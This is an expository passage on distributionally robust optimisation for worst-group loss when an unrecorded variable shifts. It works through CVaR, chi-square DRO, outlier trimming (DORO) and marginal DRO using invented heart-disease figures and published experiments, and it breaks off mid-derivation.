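# Distributionally robust optimisation for worst-group loss when the distribution shift is unmeasured

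## Why a model with low average loss can fail when an unrecorded variable shifts

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a predictive model for the worst of several populations it may be used on, instead of only for the population that supplied the training data. Machine-learning researchers adopted it because a model that is accurate on average can still do badly on some people or images, and because the population a model is used on often differs from the one in its training data. DRO requires some description of the populations to guard against, which is hard to give when they differ in a variable that nobody recorded.

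A model with parameters $\theta$ predicts a label $y$, such as a diagnosis, from features $x$, such as a patient's weight or the pixels of a photograph. The loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ measures how bad the prediction is on one example. It might be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, or the squared difference between a predicted probability and the actual outcome. Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the parameters with the smallest average loss over the training examples.

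An average counts each group of examples in proportion to its size. A group here is any part of the population with something in common, such as speakers who share an accent. Suppose 5% of a speech recogniser's users have an average loss of 1.0 and everyone else has 0.1. The overall average is only 0.145. Halving the minority's loss would lower it by 0.025, but so would cutting the loss of the other 95% by less than 0.03, so ERM does little to favour the first. The worst-group loss, which is the average loss on whichever group the model serves worst, exposes the problem (worst-group accuracy is the equivalent for accuracy). Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, call a low average with a high worst-group loss "representation disparity". They also simulated what happens if badly served users leave. Two groups began equal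 in size and equally well served, but after 500 rounds of retraining by ERM, almost no data came from one of them.

Models also do worse on small groups when they rely on a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not everywhere the model is used. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created such a correlation by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, so that most waterbirds appeared against water and most landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard image network trained by ERM reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

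Sagawa and colleagues could measure that gap because they knew the background of every image, but the equivalent information is often unavailable. Lenders in the United States, for example, may not ask loan applicants about race except to show compliance with anti-discrimination rules (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020, *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*). In medical imaging, the problem is called hidden stratification. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) lists site-specific artefacts among the shortcuts behind such failures and notes that the failures do not always correspond to the metadata developers have. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) points out that evaluation without the right metadata can also miss gaps between patient subgroups.

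### Obesity, smoking and heart disease

Populations can differ in which inputs turn up, or in what a given input implies about the label. If only the inputs change, statisticians speak of covariate shift:

$$p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{train}}(x) \neq p_{\text{test}}(x).$$

Under covariate shift, the best predictor for the training population is also the best predictor for the new population. If $p(y \mid x)$ itself changes, this is no longer guaranteed, and a single function of $x$ may not work well for both populations.

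An unmeasured variable $c$ can turn the milder case into the harder one. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts heart disease ($y$) from obesity ($x$) when smoking ($c$) is unmeasured. Obesity is a useful predictor in the general population, but it may mislead in a drug rehabilitation facility full of former smokers, because smokers are often underweight and have a high risk of heart disease. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

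| Invented figures | Not obese | Obese |
|---|---|---|
| Disease rate among non-smokers | 5% | 20% |
| Disease rate among smokers | 40% | 45% |
| Share of smokers in the training data | 10% | 5% |
| **Disease rate in the training data** | **8.5%** | **21.25%** |
| Share of smokers in the clinic | 90% | 50% |
| **Disease rate in the clinic** | **36.5%** | **32.5%** |

The rates in bold are weighted averages. For patients who are not obese, the training data give 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%, and the clinic gives 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 40% = 36.5%. In general,

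$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c).$$

The last factor, the disease rate given both obesity and smoking, is the same in the training data and the clinic. Only the weights $p(c \mid x)$ differ, so this is a covariate shift in the pair $(x, c)$. When only obesity is recorded, however, its association with disease reverses. Obese patients were two and a half times as likely as the others to be ill in the training data, but are slightly less likely to be ill in the clinic. Obesity still raises the risk among both smokers and non-smokers, so the clinic's pooled figures are an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are merged.

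At a weight-loss clinic, by contrast, nine patients in ten might be obese, but smoking might be as common within the obese and non-obese groups as it was in the training data. The disease rates given obesity would then stay at 8.5% and 21.25%, and the old model would still be right. So a missing variable does harm only if it affects the label among people with the same features and its frequency among those people changes. Statisticians call the resulting error omitted variable bias. The missing variable may be a confounder, which influences both the features and the label, but it need not be.

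ERM would miss much of this problem, as the squared losses show. The ERM model predicts 8.5% for non-obese patients and 21.25% for obese patients. Its average loss on the training data is 0.078 for non-obese patients and 0.167 for obese patients, so the overall average lies between these figures whatever the mix. Its loss is 0.339 on non-obese smokers, who make up a tenth of the non-obese training patients, but the data don't record smoking. In the clinic, where most non-obese patients smoke, the model's average loss on non-obese patients is 0.310.

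In the bird photographs, both the bird and the background are visible, so a good enough model could ignore the background and do well on all four groups. Here, a model whose only input is obesity cannot be right about both the general population and the clinic, because the correct answers for the same input are 8.5% and 36.5%. This limits every method in the field, since changing how the model is trained can only change how the error is divided between the two populations.

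### How often the label's dependence on the features changes

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on 20,000 Californian census records to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. Its accuracy fell from 81.7% in California to 71.4% in Puerto Rico, a drop of 10.3 points. Using a statistical decomposition, they attributed 89% of the drop to a change in the distribution of the label given the features. They then fitted a separate model to each place and looked for people for whom the two models gave different predictions. These were largely college graduates in business and education jobs, which suggested that command of English might matter. The dataset didn't include English proficiency, so they added it from the original census survey. Accuracy was then 81.8% in California and 79.7% in Puerto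 Rico, a drop of 2.1 points. Adding the same variable brought no significant gain when the target was South Dakota.

This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the remedy is demanding. The researchers had incomes from Puerto Rico to compare against, and the model could use the new variable in its predictions. Neither condition holds for the heart-disease model, because its designers do not know about the clinic and its users will not enter smoking status.

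Liu and colleagues also examined 169 pairs of source and target populations in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87.2% of the pairs, the change in the label given the features explained more than half of the fall. They conjecture that missing variables are the reason, and expect the problem to be milder for images and text, where the input usually contains most of what determines the label. Their data were tables of census and traffic records, so the percentage may not apply to other kinds of task. Covariate shift can also reduce accuracy. When they trained mostly on younger Californians and tested mostly on older ones, accuracy fell by 11.2 points, and they attributed none of the fall to a change in the label given the features. The best possible predictor remains the best under covariate shift, but a fitted model may have been trained on too few of the relevant cases, and the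 new population may be harder to predict.

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the trouble models have with new populations to hidden confounders. In a simulation, they varied the mean of a hidden variable across environments. The label rose with the feature within every environment, yet a linear regression on the pooled data sloped downwards. They then estimated how much the inputs, the labels and the relation between them varied across environments in eight real tabular datasets. All three varied, which they read as a sign of hidden confounding. This is weaker evidence than the simulation, because several separate causes could produce the same pattern and the estimates look unreliable. For seven of the datasets, the measured change in the label given the features is around 2, but the true quantity cannot exceed one bit for a yes-or-no label.

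### From reweighting to the worst case

The standard way to handle covariate shift is to weight each training example by $p_{\text{test}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$, so that inputs more common in the target population than in the training data count for more. Duchi and colleagues note that such methods need samples from a target population fixed in advance, but the designers of the heart-disease model have no such samples.

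Even if the exact number of obese patients in the clinic were known, weighting the training patients by obesity alone would not correct the model's predictions. It would change how much obese patients count relative to the rest, but the disease rate would remain 8.5% among patients who are not obese and 21.25% among those who are. The correct weights also depend on smoking. Among patients who are not obese, each smoker must count 9 times and each non-smoker one ninth of a time, which raises the disease rate from 8.5% to 36.5%. Computing these weights requires the smoking status of each training patient and the frequency of smoking in the clinic, and both are missing.

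DRO gives up on a single target. The designer chooses an uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$, the set of test distributions to guard against, and trains for the least favourable member:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big].$$

The inner maximum is the current model's largest expected loss over the distributions $Q$ in $\mathcal{Q}$, and the outer minimum is the smallest value of this loss over the model's parameters. If $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of all mixtures of known groups, the inner maximum equals the worst-group loss, because the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses and cannot exceed the largest of them.

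If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains the general population and the smokers' clinic, the solution to the invented example is to predict 36.5% for patients who are not obese and 32.5% for those who are. These are the predictions of a model built for the clinic alone, because even that model has a higher loss in the clinic than outside it. For non-obese patients, the loss falls from 0.310 to 0.232 in the clinic but doubles from 0.078 to 0.156 in the general population, where their predicted risk is now more than four times the true risk. A larger set makes things worse. If $\mathcal{Q}$ allowed any relation between obesity and disease, the safest prediction would be 50% for everybody, which would make the model useless.

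The main question has therefore been how to choose the set of distributions, and it predates machine learning's use of the method. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how much stock a seller should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. In 1973 Allen Soyster proposed robust optimisation, which guards against the worst value of an uncertain quantity without using probabilities. Others revived it in the late 1990s, but it tended to be too cautious, so researchers returned to sets of distributions. Early sets, including Delage and Ye's in 2010, contained every distribution with given moments, such as a mean and variance. In 2013 Ben-Tal and colleagues used neighbourhoods of the observed data, whose size the designer can tune. Machine-learning researchers later tied the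 set to groups of people or examples. Hashimoto and colleagues protected groups above a minimum size without knowing who belonged to them, and Sagawa and colleagues protected groups labelled in the training data. Duchi and colleagues confined the shift to the recorded features, while Srivastava and colleagues let it include the unmeasured variable as well, in a method they named UV-DRO.

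## Guarding against every subpopulation above a given size

Joint DRO needs neither group labels nor a guess about which variable is missing. The designer supplies one number, α, and trains against every subpopulation that makes up at least that share of the training distribution. For a training distribution $P$ over features and labels together, Duchi and colleagues define the uncertainty set as

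$$\mathcal{P}_{\alpha} = \{\, Q : P = aQ + (1-a)Q' \ \text{ for some } a \ge \alpha \text{ and some distribution } Q' \,\}.$$

A distribution $Q$ belongs to the set if $P$ is a mixture in which $Q$ has a share of at least α. With α = 0.2, the set includes the distribution of smokers if they make up at least a fifth of the data, even though nobody recorded smoking. It also includes any other fifth of the examples, since the definition does not require the members to have anything in common.

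The same set is easier to compute with when described by the density ratio $w = dQ/dP$, the factor by which $Q$ raises or lowers the weight of an example. Since $aQ$ cannot exceed $P$ anywhere, $w \le 1/a \le 1/\alpha$. Conversely, any weights between 0 and $1/\alpha$ that average 1 under $P$ define a member of the set, because the remainder $(P - \alpha Q)/(1-\alpha)$ is never negative.

### The average of the worst losses

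The inner maximum of the DRO problem is now a search over weights. The expected loss is largest when the examples with the highest losses get the full weight $1/\alpha$ and the others get none. This maximum is the average of the worst fraction α of losses, a risk measure that investors call conditional value at risk (CVaR).

A second expression for CVaR is more convenient for training. For any number $\eta$ and any allowed weights,

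$$\mathbb{E}_P[w\ell] = \eta + \mathbb{E}_P[w(\ell - \eta)] \le \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big],$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values by zero. The equality holds because the weights average 1. The inequality holds because the right-hand side drops the negative terms and gives every other term the largest possible weight. The two sides meet when $\eta$ is the loss that separates the worst fraction α from the rest and $w$ is the worst set of weights, so

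$$\max_{Q \in \mathcal{P}_\alpha} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \min_{\eta} \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big] \Big\}.$$

This dual form replaces the min-max problem with a single minimisation over $\theta$ and $\eta$, which is convex if the loss is convex in the parameters.

Suppose a model has these losses on ten training examples: 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 1.1 and 1.8. Their average is 0.5. With α = 0.2, no example may have more than five times its original weight of one tenth, so the worst distribution puts half its weight on each of the last two, and CVaR is (1.1 + 1.8)/2 = 1.45. The dual gives the same value at $\eta$ = 0.5. Only the last two losses exceed $\eta$, by 0.6 and 1.3, so the formula gives 0.5 + 5 × (0.6 + 1.3)/10 = 1.45. A poor choice of $\eta$ gives a larger number, such as 1.60 at $\eta$ = 0.3. No hidden group containing at least two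 of the ten examples can have an average loss above 1.45.

### The chi-square version

Hashimoto and colleagues use a different set, which limits the weights' average squared distance from 1 instead of their maximum. It contains every $Q$ whose chi-square divergence from $P$ is at most a radius $r$:

$$D_{\chi^2}(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[(w-1)^2\big] \le r.$$

They prove that if $r = (1/\alpha - 1)^2$, the robust risk, which is the worst expected loss over this set, is at least the loss of any hidden group of share α. The group is a component of the mixture $P$, so its density ratio $w$ lies between 0 and $1/\alpha$. If the group makes up no more than half of the data, $w$ is therefore within $1/\alpha - 1$ of 1. The average of $(w-1)^2$ is then at most $r$, so the group is in the set and its loss cannot exceed the maximum over the set.

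This radius is larger than it needs to be. Since the weights average 1 and none exceeds $1/\alpha$,

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[(w-1)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_P[w^2] - 1 \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P[w] - 1 = \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1.$$

A radius of $1/\alpha - 1$ is therefore enough, and it is smaller than the original when α is below one half. At α = 0.2, it is 4 instead of 16. No smaller radius covers every group, because a group that shares no examples with the rest of the population has a divergence of exactly $1/\alpha - 1$.

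In the example of the ten losses, the robust risk at radius 4 is 1.51, slightly above CVaR, and the worst distribution puts 63% of its weight on the worst example and 32% on the next. No reweighting of ten equally likely examples has a divergence above 9, so a radius of 16 imposes no limit, and the robust risk is 1.8, the largest single loss. In general, worst-group loss is at most CVaR, which is at most the chi-square risk at either radius.

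The chi-square risk also has a dual, which follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$\min_\eta \Big\{ \eta + \sqrt{1+r}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]\Big)^{1/2} \Big\}.$$

The published formula has $2r$ in place of $r$, which fits a divergence defined with an extra factor of one half. Examples with losses below $\eta$ again contribute nothing, but the square gives more weight to those furthest above it. Any value of $\eta$ gives a valid upper bound, so Hashimoto and colleagues fix $\eta$, minimise the average of $(\ell-\eta)_+^2$ by ordinary gradient steps, and search for the $\eta$ with the lowest bound.

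How much this protects a group depends on how the losses are spread. The bound is tight if members of the same group have similar losses, and loose if a group with a low average has a few members with very high losses. In a favourable example, nine tenths of the people are near −1 on a line and the others are near 1, and the loss is the distance from the model's single estimate. ERM gives an estimate of about −1, while chi-square DRO gives one close to 0, so both groups have about the same loss.

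### Groups that shrink because the model serves them badly

Hashimoto and colleagues base their simulation of retraining and departing users on a simple retention model. In it, the expected number of users in group $k$ at the next round is

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(\mathcal{R}_k(\theta^{(t)})\big) + b_k.$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_k$ is the group's average loss, $\nu$ is the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. Suppose that 1,000 people join each group every round and that the fraction who leave equals the error rate. A group with a constant error rate of 20% settles at 5,000 users, and a group with a constant error rate of 50% settles at 2,000. Under ERM, the smaller group counts for less in training, so its error rises and more of its members leave. The paper calls this process disparity amplification.

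A simpler case shows how groups of equal size can become unequal. Suppose half the users want the answer −1 and half want 1, the loss is the squared distance from the model's answer, and $\nu = e^{-\text{loss}}$. ERM answers 0, which gives both groups the same loss. But if one group becomes slightly larger, ERM's answer moves towards it, and the gap in size then grows by about 10% a round.

DRO prevents this if the robust risk stays below a threshold in every round, because no group falls below the minimum share. The threshold depends on how users respond to bad service, and the authors concede that the condition is hard to verify in practice. In the simulation, accuracy on the minority group collapsed under ERM after about 300 rounds in most runs, whereas DRO kept it at about 80%.

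They also tested the idea on people, through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker retyped ten tweets on an on-screen keyboard that suggested the next word. The training corpus contained 366,361 tweets, some in African-American English and the rest in Standard American English. The researchers set the share of African-American English at 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90%, and trained one simple language model by ERM and one by DRO at each share. For each of the ten models, they assigned 50 workers to each dialect, 1,000 in all. A survey then asked how happy the workers were with the task, from 1 to 5, and whether they would use the suggestions in their own writing. The researchers used the second answer as the retention rate.

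The researchers interpolated between the five shares and ran the retention model on the results. For African-American English, median satisfaction was 3.7 under ERM and 4.0 under DRO, and the share of users who stayed was 70% under ERM and 85% under DRO. For Standard American English, both measures were slightly lower under DRO. These figures support the idea that training for the worst case can keep minority users, but nobody observed users leaving over time. The dialect labels also describe the tweets workers were assigned, regardless of the dialect they spoke themselves, and workers rated their satisfaction with the whole task. Their comments suggested that they valued the completion of slang more than that of common words, so the training loss did not quite match their satisfaction.

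### Unlucky, misclassified and mislabelled examples

The guarantee covers every subpopulation that is large enough, including those whose examples have nothing in common except a high loss. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore advise against using their method for decisions on loans, criminality or admissions, where the group that DRO protects may not be one that has suffered discrimination.

CVaR can be far higher than a group's average loss, as the invented heart-disease figures show. Among patients who are not obese, ERM predicts a risk of 8.5%. The squared loss is 0.837 for each patient who falls ill and 0.007 for each of the others. Smokers make up a tenth of these patients and have an average loss of 0.339. With α = 0.1, the worst tenth consists of everyone who fell ill plus a few who didn't, and CVaR is 0.71. More than half of the ill patients are non-smokers who fell ill by chance.

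Minimising CVaR over these patients gives a prediction of 50%, at which everyone's loss is 0.25. This helps the smokers, whose loss could not fall below 0.24 under any single prediction, but it more than triples the average loss over all non-obese patients, from 0.078 to 0.25. A designer who knew who smoked could have reached 0.24 for smokers by predicting 40% for everyone, with an overall average of 0.177. The extra loss arises because CVaR treats chance in the labels as if it were a group. Marginal DRO avoids this by defining subpopulations on the recorded features alone.

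The problem is more serious for classification, because an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. The worst fifth of the data then contains as many misclassified examples as will fit, so CVaR at α = 0.2 is five times the error rate, up to a maximum of 1. For example, suppose one classifier is wrong on 10% of every group, and another is wrong on 9% of the data, with all its errors in a group that makes up a fifth of the population. The second classifier is wrong on 45% of that group, but its CVaR is 0.45, compared with 0.50 for the first, so joint DRO selects the second, as ERM does.

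Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that for a broad family of sets, including the chi-square one, the classifier with the lower error rate also has the lower robust risk, unless the robust risk has already reached 1. They attribute this to the set being too flexible, since each example's weight can vary independently of the others.

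In practice, practitioners train classifiers on a smoother substitute for the error rate, such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues show that this does not remove the difficulty. The worst-case weight of an example depends only on its loss, so at a solution the reweighting has the same effect as a loss function that increases faster for badly predicted examples. Minimising the average of this steeper loss is still ERM, but more sensitive to outliers. They prove that, for common loss functions and a model flexible enough to represent any function, the robust objective has a solution that makes the same classifications as the best classifier for the training distribution. A less flexible model may produce a different classifier, so the theorem does not rule out gains in practice. The argument also does not apply in the same way to regression, where training and testing usually use the same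 loss.

Their experiments with linear classifiers were nevertheless discouraging. They measured the error under the worst change in class proportions, averaged over 50 random splits of each of eight datasets. DRO without group labels had a lower worst-case error than ERM on two datasets, the same on one and a higher one on five. When the groups were subcategories of the classes, it did worse than ERM on all four datasets. Specifying which groups might shift worked much better. On a census dataset, the worst-case error fell from 30.4% to 19.1%, while the ordinary error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%.

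Mislabelled examples cause similar trouble, because a model that has learned the right pattern has a high loss on a wrong label. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) studied this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Both CVaR and chi-square DRO were less accurate than ERM, on average and on the worst group, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. The researchers then removed the 200 examples with the highest loss under an ERM model, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples. Both DRO methods became stable and accurate when trained on the remaining examples.

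That alone would be weak evidence, since the procedure also removes correctly recorded cases that are hard to predict. The researchers then ran a better test, flipping 20% of the remaining labels at random. DRO's accuracy and stability fell sharply, while ERM's fell only a little.

Noise can mislead DRO even when the groups are known. In *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to imitate three expert models, one each for mathematics, code and instruction following. They used DRO to give more training to whichever domain was furthest behind. The domain that appeared worst changed 52 times in 145 steps. In more than half of the steps without sudden spikes, the gap between the worst domain and the next worst was smaller than one standard deviation of the noise. After one spike, the weight on code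 rose from 0.30 to 0.56 and stayed high, although code was no longer the worst domain.

### Trimming the highest losses

Zhai and colleagues responded with DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation), which discards the very highest losses before looking for the worst subpopulation. They assume that the observed data are a mixture,

$$P_{\text{train}} = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon \tilde{P},$$

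in which $P$ is the clean distribution and $\tilde{P}$ can be anything. At each training step, the algorithm sorts the losses in a batch, drops the largest fraction $\varepsilon$, and takes a gradient step on the CVaR or chi-square risk of the rest.

With $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, trimming removes the largest of the ten losses above, 1.8. A fifth of the remaining nine examples is 1.8 examples, so the trimmed CVaR averages the loss of 1.1 at full weight and the loss of 0.5 at four fifths weight, which gives 0.83 instead of 1.45. This helps if the discarded example had a wrong label, but if it was a correctly recorded member of a small group, trimming has removed part of the group that DRO was supposed to protect.

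The researchers tested the method on COMPAS and two larger datasets, CelebA and CivilComments. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of faces, and the task was to recognise blond hair. CivilComments has 269,038 training comments, and the task was to identify toxic ones. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, over 4 groups for COMPAS and 16 for each of the others.

| Method in Zhai and colleagues | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
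|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with trimming | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| Chi-square DRO | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| Chi-square DRO with trimming | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

Trimming raised worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons. The largest gain was for CVaR on CelebA, while the gain for chi-square DRO on the same data was well within the margin of error. Even untrimmed CVaR beat ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 12 points, so joint DRO can improve a classifier. However, untrimmed CVaR's average accuracy was 82.8%, against 95.0% for ERM. Training used no group labels, but the researchers used them on validation data to choose α, $\varepsilon$ and the stopping point, and they found no satisfactory way to choose a model without them.

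The theory behind DORO requires $\varepsilon$ to be at least the true fraction of outliers, and the losses on clean data to have bounded moments, which limits how often very large losses occur. If $\sigma$ bounds the root-mean-square loss, the worst-group loss on clean data is at most the larger of three times the trimmed CVaR and

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}.$$

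For α = 0.2 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, the second quantity is 1.5$\sigma$. The guarantee is vacuous for small groups. The smallest group in CelebA has a share of about 0.008, and the researchers guess that about 0.005 of the data are outliers. The second quantity is then almost 27$\sigma$, whereas the moment assumption alone limits the group's loss to about 11$\sigma$. Some of their CelebA experiments used $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, which would be enough to discard the smallest group entirely.

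Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, point out that the guarantees apply to the exact minimiser of the trimmed risk, which the algorithm is not guaranteed to find. They give a counterexample with α = 1, which reduces the task to estimating an average. The clean points follow a high-dimensional normal distribution centred at zero, so nearly all of them lie at about the same distance from zero. The outliers all sit at a single point at that distance. The initial estimate is the average of all the data, which lies slightly towards the outliers, so the points with the highest losses are clean ones on the opposite side. Trimming removes those, and the estimate moves closer to the outliers. Wrong labels that a model has already begun to fit could survive in the same way, because trimming removes points based only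 on their loss.

Their own method replaces the trimming with a robust estimate of averages. For linear models with suitable convex losses, its error is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. However, it guards against a different shift, in which the inputs move a limited average distance and their labels stay the same. The distributions this allows need not include a hidden group with a different relation between features and label.

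Other researchers have kept the trimming. *Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression* (2026) analyses how leaving the extreme tail of losses out of an average, much as trimmed CVaR does, affects the estimator's sensitivity to contaminated data. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, extend DORO to models that predict how long patients will survive. In the standard Cox model, a patient's contribution to the loss depends on who else was still under observation at the time, so an algorithm cannot just sort individual losses and drop the largest. Kim and colleagues instead alternate between adjusting two sets of weights, one that reduces the influence of suspected outliers and one that concentrates on the worst-served fraction of the remaining data. When the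 loss is a plain sum over examples, their objective includes trimmed CVaR as a special case.

Kim and colleagues measured success by the C-index, roughly the share of pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. In a simulation with 8% of the training data from a minority and 2% outliers, the worst-group C-index was about 0.55 for the standard Cox model and close to 0.70 for their method. On METABRIC, a breast-cancer dataset, they altered the survival times of the 2% of training patients with the highest predicted risk. With linear models, the worst-group C-index was 0.50 for a standard Cox model, 0.57 for chi-square DRO and 0.61 for the new method. On a second dataset, chi-square DRO scored 0.626 and the new method 0.631, a negligible difference given a standard deviation of almost 0.04 between runs. They chose their settings without group labels, using the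 highest losses on validation data, which makes this a stricter test than the one on CelebA. However, the outliers were artificial, and their survival times were altered to contradict the predicted risks, which favours methods that look for high losses.

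## Limiting the worst case to shifts in the recorded features

Trimming discards the highest losses whatever caused them. Marginal DRO, the method of Duchi and colleagues, averages out chance in the labels before it looks for the worst subpopulation. A patient who falls ill against the odds no longer counts as badly served on that account alone. What counts is the average loss over everyone with the same features, which is the conditional risk:

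$$\mu(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y) \mid x\big].$$

The uncertainty set still contains every subpopulation of share α, but the subpopulations are now distributions $Q_X$ of the features alone, and the labels given the features stay as they were. The argument that turned joint DRO into the CVaR of the losses now gives the CVaR of the conditional risk:

$$\max_{Q_X} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q_X}[\mu(x)] = \min_\eta \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\mu(x) - \eta)_+\big] \Big\}.$$

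Suppose that α = 0.2 and that a model's loss is 0 or 2, with equal probability, on 80% of the data. On the other 20%, which the features identify, its loss is always 1.5. Two fifths of all examples have a loss of 2, more than enough to fill the worst fifth, so the joint DRO objective is 2. Its worst-case distribution contains no examples from the minority, even though the minority has the higher average loss. Reducing the minority's loss from 1.5 to 1 would leave the objective at 2, so training would not favour that improvement. Marginal DRO uses the conditional risk, which is 1 for the majority and 1.5 for the minority. Its worst-case distribution is therefore exactly the minority, and its objective is 1.5. The same reduction would lower this objective to 1.

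The marginal figure can never exceed the joint one, because averaging losses before taking the worst fraction can only bring the extremes closer together. The two are equal if the features determine the label, since there is then no chance to average out. (Names vary: *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses "marginal CVaR" for the CVaR of the raw losses, which is joint DRO.)

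Averaging can also correct joint DRO's choice of classifier. One classifier in the previous section was wrong on 10% of every group, and another on 45% of one group and nowhere else. If the errors are random given the features, marginal DRO's worst-case losses at α = 0.2 are 0.10 and 0.45, so it selects the first classifier, whereas joint DRO selected the second. In a task such as recognising birds, however, the label is almost certain given the image, so the conditional risk is close to 0 or 1 for each image. Marginal DRO can then differ much from joint DRO only if it also averages in some way over similar images.

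### What the recorded features cannot reveal

Marginal DRO needs no group labels, but the recorded features must distinguish the group. If they did not distinguish the 20%, the conditional risk would be 1.1 for everybody, and the worst-case risk from marginal DRO would equal the ordinary average.

In the heart-disease example, for instance, ERM's predictions of 8.5% and 21.25% minimise the conditional risk for both kinds of patient. They therefore also minimise the worst-case risk over any set of mixtures of the two, and marginal DRO leaves them unchanged. These predictions are better than the 50% that joint DRO gave for patients who are not obese, but marginal DRO does not improve the predictions for the smokers among those patients. Duchi and colleagues extend the method to hidden confounders by assuming a limit on their effect.

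The same reasoning applies to any model flexible enough to fit every input separately, given unlimited data. Marginal DRO can change the solution only if the model must trade accuracy at some inputs for accuracy at others, as a straight line does, or if there are too few data to determine the best prediction at every input.

A designer can also guard against shifts in only some of the features, such as location, by averaging the loss over the others. The worst-case loss gets lower as fewer features define the subpopulations, and with no features it equals the ordinary average loss.

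### Estimating an average from one label

The conditional risk is an average over labels, but most datasets contain only one label per input. In medical data, for example, each patient either falls ill or does not. The obvious estimate of $\mu(x_i)$ is the single observed loss $\ell_i$, and taking the CVaR of those estimates gives joint DRO again. Adding patients does not help, because each new patient also has only one outcome. In the example above, the estimate stays near 2 however large the dataset is.

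Repeated labels solve the problem where they are available. If several annotators label each input, the designer can average their losses and take the CVaR of the averages. For losses between 0 and $M$, Duchi and colleagues prove that with $n$ inputs and $m$ labels for each, the error for a fixed model is at most of the order of

$$\frac{M}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{1}{\min(m, n)}}.$$

The number of labels per input therefore matters as much as the number of inputs. In the example, two labels per input are no better than one, because a quarter of the majority, or a fifth of all the data, would have a loss of 2 on both labels. With unlimited inputs, the estimate would be 2 for two labels per input, 1.63 for four and 1.53 for ten, against a true value of 1.5. Ten labels per input are possible when annotators give opinions about a photograph, but not when the label is a patient's outcome, which can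 be observed only once.

The alternative is to assume that similar inputs have similar conditional risks, so that labels from nearby inputs can be used in place of repeated labels for the same input. Formally, the conditional risk is assumed to be Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a constant times the distance between two inputs. The assumption depends on how the designer measures distance. Two patients who are close in weight and age may still differ in another recorded feature that matters more.

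To use this assumption without estimating $\mu$ directly, Duchi and colleagues start from the identity

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu(x)-\eta)_+\big] = \max_{0 \le h(x) \le 1} \mathbb{E}\big[h(x)\,(\ell(\theta;x,y)-\eta)\big].$$

The function $h$ sets the weight on each input. Because it depends on the features alone, random variation in the labels averages out on the right-hand side, and the best choice is $h = 1$ where $\mu$ exceeds $\eta$ and 0 elsewhere. The formula uses only observed losses. On a finite sample with no repeated inputs, however, $h$ could equal 1 on exactly the examples whose losses happen to exceed $\eta$, and the result would be joint DRO. Requiring $h$ to vary smoothly prevents this, because $h$ then cannot be high for one patient and low for a near-identical one.

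An on-off function is not smooth, so the method replaces the average excess over $\eta$ with a larger quantity, its $p$-norm, for some $p$ between 1 and 2:

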